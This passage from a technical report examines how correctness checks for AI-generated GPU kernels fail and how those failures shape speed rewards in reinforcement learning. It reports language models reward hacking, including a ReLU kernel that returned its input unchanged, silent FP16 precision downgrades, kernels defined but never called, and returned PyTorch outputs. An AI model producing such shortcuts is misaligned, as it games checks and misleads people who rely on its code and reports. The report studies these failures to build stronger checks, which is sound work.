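Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the programs are equivalent. Volta can compare full attention kernels this way, and checking the formulas took less than three minutes on every benchmark. Z3, a general-purpose solver, couldn't prove that the FlashAttention kernels without causal masking are equivalent to the plain version.

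Driscoll and colleagues designed Volta to model values as real numbers because a checker that modelled every rounding would reject most optimized kernels. Volta therefore treats conversions between formats as leaving the number unchanged, so, like DIRIGO and RACER, it can't detect a precision downgrade.

Volta proved the Stanford group's fast FP16 convolution kernel equivalent to a plain reference, though it also found that the code reads beyond the end of an array. The proof is valid for real numbers, but the kernel still breaks a contract that requires FP32 products.

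Volta has other limits that matter for a speed reward. It needs fixed sizes, can't handle sorting or other code whose path depends on the data, and doesn't support square roots, which rules out most normalisation layers. It also checks only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way, so a kernel that did its work only in the first block would pass. Driscoll and colleagues note that a tester can check several blocks in parallel, but this takes more computation.

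### What a proof would have to cover

The PTX code that Volta reads contains the explicit conversions. A checker could label each value with the least precise format it has passed through, and reject a kernel if an output depends on a value labelled FP16, TF32 or BF16 when the contract requires FP32. Combined with a proof of equality in real numbers, this check would rule out plain casts for every input, without needing a tolerance.

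The labels would also have to cover rounding that happens without a conversion instruction, such as the rounding inside a TF32 matrix instruction. Calls to closed-source libraries would have to be banned or covered by a separate guarantee. The checker would have to examine every thread block and confirm that the code it analysed is the code that runs.

A check based only on precision labels would reject the hi/lo decomposition because it multiplies FP16 numbers, even though the combined result is nearly as accurate as FP32. It would also accept numerically unstable formulas. A softmax that doesn't subtract the maximum can overflow, and a variance computed in one pass can lose most of its significant digits, even when both stay in FP32 and are mathematically equivalent to the reference.

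To judge these cases correctly, a proof has to show that no intermediate value overflows and bound the total rounding error for a stated range of inputs. Driscoll and colleagues point out that worst-case bounds become huge for contrived inputs when a kernel reorders its operations. The task's owner would still have to decide how large a proven error to accept, and that limit is itself a tolerance.

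## Measuring what a check misses and using it as a reward

Every practical check lets some wrong kernels through, so a tester should find out which ones before using the check as a reward. The direct way is to break correct kernels on purpose and count how many the check still accepts.

### Mutation analysis for kernel checks

Software testers have scored their tests this way since the 1970s, under the name mutation analysis. The classical method assumes that outputs either match or don't, so it needs some changes for a check with a tolerance. *Measuring the Checker* adapts it to KernelBench in five steps:

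1. Start from correct CUDA code. PyTorch's fastest routines come from closed libraries, so a language model wrote a CUDA version of each task, and an automatic comparison with the reference kept only the versions that agreed. This gave 188 tasks.
2. Inject faults. Each of about 120 rules rewrites one pattern in the code, such as changing a plus to a minus or ending a loop one step early. Every place where a rule applies gives one mutant, for a total of 10,303.
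3. Discard the 1,594 mutants that don't compile and the 456 that duplicate another mutant or change nothing.
4. Look for a witness for each remaining mutant. This is an input on which the mutant fails the tolerance check and the correct kernel passes. The search found witnesses for 7,384 mutants.
5. Score any check by the share of those 7,384 faults that it detects.

The witness makes the score fair by excluding mutants that no comparison of outputs can detect. Some of these only renumber the blocks of work, which doesn't change the output, and others write past the end of a tensor into unused memory. Counting them would lower every check's score regardless of its quality. Requiring the correct kernel to pass on the same input also rules out inputs that are too harsh for FP32 arithmetic.

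The method is practical because NVIDIA's run-time compiler takes 84 milliseconds per mutant. PyTorch's usual route takes about 200 seconds per mutant, so the whole set would take 24 days.

KernelBench's original check, which used five random inputs and set both tolerances to 10⁻², missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faults (16.9%). The table omits 22 faults that *Measuring the Checker* leaves out of its breakdown by family.

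| Family | Faults | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | Plus becomes minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Two axes swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | A maximum becomes a minimum |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | Last block never processed |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | Threads no longer wait for each other |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Result stored through FP16 |

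The check missed about 10% of the faults on the median task, but between 40% and 73% on some transposed convolutions and reductions.

Whole networks are at least as hard to check. On 48 of them, the official inputs missed 17.3% of the faults with a witness. This is a lower limit because the search for witnesses was much shallower. Of all mutants that differ from the original, with or without a witness, 43% survived, compared with 25.7% on the smaller tasks. The survival rate was 90% in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, and 11% in ResNet-18, which normalises its values repeatedly. *Measuring the Checker* concludes that long chains without normalisation hide faults in their early layers.

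### What the 78.6% covers

The miss rate for precision faults applies to a tolerance of 10⁻², which KernelBench has since tightened to 10⁻⁴ for FP32. At the new tolerance, storing an output larger than 0.5 in FP16 often fails the check, so the miss rate should be lower, but *Measuring the Checker* didn't measure it.

The family is also small, and 183 of its 271 faults come from a single rule that stores a result through FP16. The check missed 169 of those 183 and about half of the other 88. Many of the 88 are errors such as mistyped constants or softmax kernels that don't subtract the maximum, rather than switches to a less precise format. No rule casts the inputs of a matrix multiplication to FP16 or TF32, the downgrade that optimizers have used most visibly. The CUDA versions are simple and don't use tensor cores.

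The witness requirement probably makes the check look better at catching downgrades than it is. A fault counts only if it has a witness, meaning a valid input that pushes its error above 10⁻². Storing a number in FP16 changes it by at most 0.05% within the format's normal range, so a witness for such a fault presumably causes an overflow or a rounding error that a later step magnifies. A downgrade that stays within tolerance on every valid input isn't counted, even if the contract forbids it.

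A tester who cares about precision should therefore write a few extra mutants for the contract: one that casts the inputs to a lower-precision format, one that stores partial sums in such a format, and one that does both. These mutants are faults under the contract, so they should stay in the count even if no input exposes them.

The miss rates are for injected faults, so they don't measure how often generated code is wrong. In a small test of whether the faults were realistic, a language model wrote 60 optimized kernels without seeing the list of faults. Three were incorrect. One didn't compile, one crashed on a misaligned memory access, and one returned wrong values.

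### Two chosen inputs or five random ones

Once a tester has recorded which inputs detect which mutants, choosing test inputs becomes a covering problem. A simple method picks the input that detects the most mutants, removes those mutants from the list and repeats. *Measuring the Checker* did this separately for each task. To test for overfitting, it also chose inputs using half of each task's mutants and scored them on the other half.

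| Inputs per task | All faults | Held-out faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 official random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Two well-chosen inputs therefore do much better than five random ones and take less compute. The best pair usually consists of an ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The 100% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the list includes only faults that at least one input in the collection detects. The held-out faults are a better test, but they come from the same rules and tasks. The chosen inputs catch 94.8% of these new examples of known mistakes, but they could still miss a kind of fault that no rule describes.

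Telling a language model what kinds of fault to expect helps it write test inputs that expose them. Of 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed, random fuzzing detected 21.6%. Inputs from a model told only that tests may miss subtle bugs detected 42.9%. Inputs from a model given a description of the fault families and the safe magnitudes detected 61.0%, and those from a model given the actual faulty lines detected 57.3%. The model with the description was allowed to write more test suites per task, which may explain its lead over the model with the faulty lines. The extra suites also account for part of its gain over fuzzing, but that gain is still large enough to matter.

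### What KernelBench-Verified changed

*KernelBench-Verified* tightened KernelBench's check without measuring its misses in this way. It tests each kernel on four versions of the task's random inputs, which it doesn't show to the model:

| Inputs | Intended to expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and accumulated error |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Mistakes near zero, such as division by a tiny variance |
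| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive values |

A kernel must pass on all four with both tolerances at 10⁻³. It is then timed on the unchanged inputs against PyTorch with TF32 switched on.

GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 under the standard protocol to 0.88 under the new one. Most of that fall comes from the faster baseline, so it doesn't measure how much cheating the old check had allowed. On tasks that chain several operations, the TF32 baseline alone nearly halved the average, while the hidden inputs lowered it only from 0.88 to 0.85. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change of baseline. A large part of that drop can come from one kernel. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged scored 374×, and replacing it with one that matches PyTorch's speed would lower a geometric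 mean over 100 tasks by about 6%.

The stricter check also combines two changes, the four input versions and the tighter tolerance, and *KernelBench-Verified* didn't separate their effects. *Measuring the Checker* did, using its mutants. Across 8,215 faults in operators and whole networks, the stricter check detected 8.5 percentage points more of them than the original. The input versions contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5.

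Rescaling the inputs gains so little partly because it never changes their shape. It also does almost nothing to expose a cast to FP16 in a plain matrix multiplication, because multiplying all the inputs by a constant scales the result and the rounding error together, and the products of uniform inputs remain positive and don't cancel. In the earlier example with 4,096 terms, the cast caused an error of about 0.006, while a tolerance of 10⁻³ allows an error of about 1.

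Some wrong kernels passed even the new check. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the source of all 453 accepted kernels that beat the TF32 baseline. Both flagged six, and human reviewers judged four of those to be hacks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one of these for a network that normalises 32 vectors to length 1, joins them and normalises the result. The kernel replaces the last normalisation with division by √32. This gives the right answer unless one of the 32 vectors is nearly zero, which didn't happen in any of the four input versions.

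### How a stricter check can raise the average speedup

Tightening KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ raised some models' average speedups on single operations, because it mostly removed slow kernels. The last column below gives the average speedup of the excluded tasks, inferred from the other figures. It is approximate because a slower kernel that passed may have replaced a rejected one.

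| Model | Solved at 10⁻³ | Speedup | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup | Implied speedup on excluded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46 | 71% | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32 | 72% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.5's excluded kernels were about six times slower than PyTorch, and Kimi's were about 25 times slower. *KernelBench-Verified* attributes the exclusions to large reductions such as layer normalisation. It estimates a relative rounding error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a sum of a million terms and up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ for several operations in sequence. It also cites softmax, which is an odd example because the benchmark's long softmax has outputs so small that even zeros pass at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

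Anyone comparing two tolerances should compute both averages over the same tasks. They could also use fast_p instead, which is calculated as a share of all tasks, so rejecting a slow kernel doesn't change it.

### One bad kernel among a hundred

A miss rate that is tolerable for a single kernel can be far too high for a search. Suppose 2% of candidates are wrong, fast and accepted. The chance that a search over n independent candidates finds at least one is

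1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 87% for n = 100. If the wrong kernel is faster than the correct ones, the search will return it as the winner.

| Wrong, fast and accepted | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | practically 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

The assumed 2% is plausible. If 12% of candidates had a fault and the check missed 16.9% of the faulty ones, about 2% of all candidates would be wrong and accepted. In the audit for *KernelBench-Verified*, the four confirmed hacks were 0.9% of the accepted fast kernels. Including the eight transposed convolutions that only Claude flagged raises the share to 2.6%.

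The formula also assumes that wrong candidates are accepted at the same rate on every task. In practice, shortcuts are concentrated on certain tasks. If a fifth of the candidates were wrong but accepted on 10% of tasks, and none were on the rest, the average would still be 2%. A search over 100 candidates would then almost certainly return a wrong kernel on those 10% of tasks and never on the rest. The overall failure rate would be about 10% instead of 87%, but running the search again with new samples wouldn't help on the tasks that have a shortcut.

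A mutation score is of limited use in designing a speed reward because it counts every fault equally, whereas a search for fast code favors faults that save time. Skipping half a sum or casting to FP16 can make code fast enough to be selected, but changing a plus to a minus saves no time. A tester should therefore time the mutants as well as check them, and look first at those that pass and run faster than the original.

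### Rewarding wrong code and rejecting correct code

In reinforcement learning, false acceptances do harm even when nobody deploys the wrong kernel, because the model learns from it. Many projects use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each task and learns from how each score compares with the others. In the version that Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used to train a CUDA-writing model, the signal for an answer is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A kernel scores

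0.3 + (PyTorch's time / kernel's time)

if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical group of 16 kernels, 15 are correct and as fast as PyTorch, so each scores 1.3. The other is wrong but passes the check with a threefold speedup, so it scores 3.3. The mean score is 1.425 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives the wrong kernel a signal of about +3.9 and each correct kernel a signal of about −0.26. The training step therefore makes the wrong kernel more likely and the 15 correct ones less likely.

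The result is the same if the other 15 kernels fail and score 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. This is why Baronio and colleagues warn that hacked kernels get disproportionate weight when a model can't yet solve a task honestly. In their early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the hacks were often the only answers with a positive reward, and the model failed to learn. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, and added stricter rules.

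If a check wrongly rejects the only correct kernel in a group, every kernel scores 0, all the signals are zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If other kernels in the group pass, the rejected one gets a negative signal and the model learns to avoid a valid method. Baronio and colleagues saw a similar problem with kernels that needed only a small fix to work. Because these scored 0, the model learned to write safe, slow code instead. To fix this, they let the model revise its kernel over several turns and gave each turn 40% of the next turn's score, 16% of the one after that, and so on. This rewards a failed attempt that leads to a good kernel, but it also rewards every turn that leads to a wrong kernel the check accepts.

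The two errors interact. Suppose the model can write a correct kernel with a speedup of 1.2 or use a shortcut that makes the kernel faster but wrong. The shortcut gets more reward on average if the check accepts it often enough. The table gives the acceptance rate at which both options get the same average reward, for three published rewards. *Dr. Kernel* uses 1 plus the speedup, capped at 3, and the speed reward in *TritonRL*, another project that trains kernel-writing models, is the speedup capped at 2.

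| Reward | Shortcut at 3× | Shortcut at 283× | Shortcut at 3×, with 20% of honest kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 45% | 0.5% | 36% |
| Dr. Kernel | 55% | 55% | 44% |
| TritonRL | 60% | 60% | 48% |

Without a cap, a shortcut like the 283× softmax raises the expected reward even if the check catches it 99 times out of 100. A cap removes that problem and rarely lowers the reward for legitimate code, since legitimate speedups above 3 are uncommon. It helps much less against precision downgrades, whose speedups are often around 2 or 3. A cast to FP16 on uniform inputs also passes a loose check almost every time, so its pass rate is far above any of the break-even rates.

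The last column shows that false rejections make shortcuts more attractive by lowering the average reward for honest work. Tightening a tolerance until it rejects many correct reductions can therefore encourage shortcuts if some still pass. In a training run, false acceptance is still usually the worse error, because an optimizer can learn to produce the same accepted fault repeatedly, whereas scattered false rejections mostly slow learning. The exception is a check that always rejects a whole class of correct kernels, such as every large reduction, since the model then never learns to write them.

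### Checks in three training projects

Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 KernelBench tasks. They ran each kernel before the reference, so a kernel that skipped part of the work couldn't pass with output left over from the reference. They also scored code 0 if it called PyTorch's own operations or fell back on the reference when the kernel failed.

After training, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. These gains come from the whole training method. Baronio and colleagues don't report a run with the old order, so the effect of that change alone is unknown. The same kind of check produced the reward and the final scores, so any fault it misses could affect both.

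*Dr. Kernel* compares training with and without a check that the generated Triton kernels actually run. Some of its models had learned to define a kernel and never call it. One layer normalisation example also skipped the real computation in PyTorch's training mode, which is the default and the mode the test used. The check records which Triton kernels run in both training and evaluation modes, and marks code as incorrect if none does. The model stopped improving after about 50 training steps without the check but kept improving with it. With the check, the share of hacked answers on chained tasks also fell from about 20% to 3%.

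That fall shows that the model learned to satisfy this check, which requires a kernel to run but not to do anything useful. In one of the project's examples, the generated kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time and PyTorch for the rest. *Dr. Kernel* responded by adding the generated kernels' share of the running time to the reward. None of this tests numerical accuracy more strictly than before. The kernels in which Shah and Shrestha found so many violations come from this project's public training data. They were probably written by GPT-5, which supplied the examples for the first training stage, so their faults don't show what the speed reward taught the model.

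Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, compare outputs on five random inputs and add two checks on the code. A rule-based check looks for a Triton kernel that the program calls, and a large language model judges whether the kernel does the required work. Code that fails either check earns nothing. They reward the optimization plan in the model's answer for speedup and the code only for correctness, so a correct implementation of a slow plan still gets full credit.

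The extra checks change the measured results of other models. AutoTriton, an earlier model, solved 94% of the chained tasks when only the outputs counted and 1% when the code also had to do the work in Triton. Most of the rejected programs returned correct values that PyTorch had computed. On single operations, AutoTriton's figures were 87% and 57%. The best version of TritonRL solved 88% of the single operations under either standard.

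Training with the extra checks didn't make invalid code more common. On chained tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks with at least one valid answer from 55% to 63% in one version of the model and from 88% to 91% in another. Varying the input shapes during training raised correctness on single operations from 76% to 88% in one version but left the other at 78%, so the benefit is uncertain.

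### Does training increase precision downgrades?

None of these three projects shows that training on a speed reward makes precision downgrades more common. Their results on cheating cover unused kernels, missing work and calls to PyTorch. A kernel that casts its inputs to FP16 can pass every check they describe for those hacks.

The closest evidence comes from Woo and colleagues, who compared two earlier models, KernelLLM and AutoTriton, with the general-purpose models they were built on. Both wrote more code without a working kernel after fine-tuning. This suggests that training with a weak check can teach a model to leave out work. But the comparison did not cover precision, and a reward for speed was probably not the cause. KernelLLM had learned from compiler-generated examples, and AutoTriton was rewarded only for correctness, according to *Dr. Kernel*.

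There is better evidence that optimizers use precision downgrades without further training. The Stanford group's search switched to FP16 in its second round, and Lin and colleagues flagged 259 downgraded kernels from their agents. A reward for speed that ignores small errors favors such downgrades, so training on it probably makes a model use them more, but these studies don't measure how much more.

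In a suitable experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same FP32 tasks, one with a loose tolerance and one with a check that reliably detects casts. At regular intervals, they would count the casts and TF32 instructions in the compiled code from both copies. This count wouldn't depend on either check, and comparing it with the count from before training would show how much training added.

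### Checking in three stages

A strict check on every candidate is expensive, and a loose check alone isn't safe under selection. A tester can divide the work:

1. **Every candidate gets a cheap check.** It uses two or three chosen inputs with fresh random values, runs the kernel before the reference, and searches the code for forbidden casts. The reward has a cap, and a kernel that beats the hardware's speed limit for the contracted format scores 0 until someone has examined it.
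2. **The winners get a stricter check.** This one uses an FP64 reference, inputs that make the arithmetic exact where the operation allows it, more input patterns, and a memory checker. The tester starts with the fastest kernel and goes down the list until one passes.
3. **A person reads the suspicious ones.** These include every implausible speedup and a random sample of ordinary winners. The softmax that normalised each chunk separately scored only 1.741×, so a review of extreme speedups alone would have missed it.

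If the second stage catches 90% of the wrong kernels that pass the first, the share that gets through falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one gets through in a search over 100 candidates falls from 87% to 18%. This assumes that the stricter second stage tests something different from the first. If both stages use positive inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻³, the second will accept the same casts as the first.

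Every kernel accepted during training changes the model, so the tester should run the stricter check on a random sample of accepted kernels throughout the run. If 2% of accepted kernels are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong kernel. The tester shouldn't show the model which of the stricter tests a kernel failed. *KernelBench-Verified* warns that a model with this feedback could adjust its code to pass the hidden inputs without fixing the fault.

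When a reviewer finds a new shortcut, the tester can turn it into a mutation rule, apply it to the other tasks and count how many of the resulting mutants the fast check accepts. If it accepts many, the check needs a new input or a code rule before training continues, and any kernels that used the shortcut should be removed from the training data.
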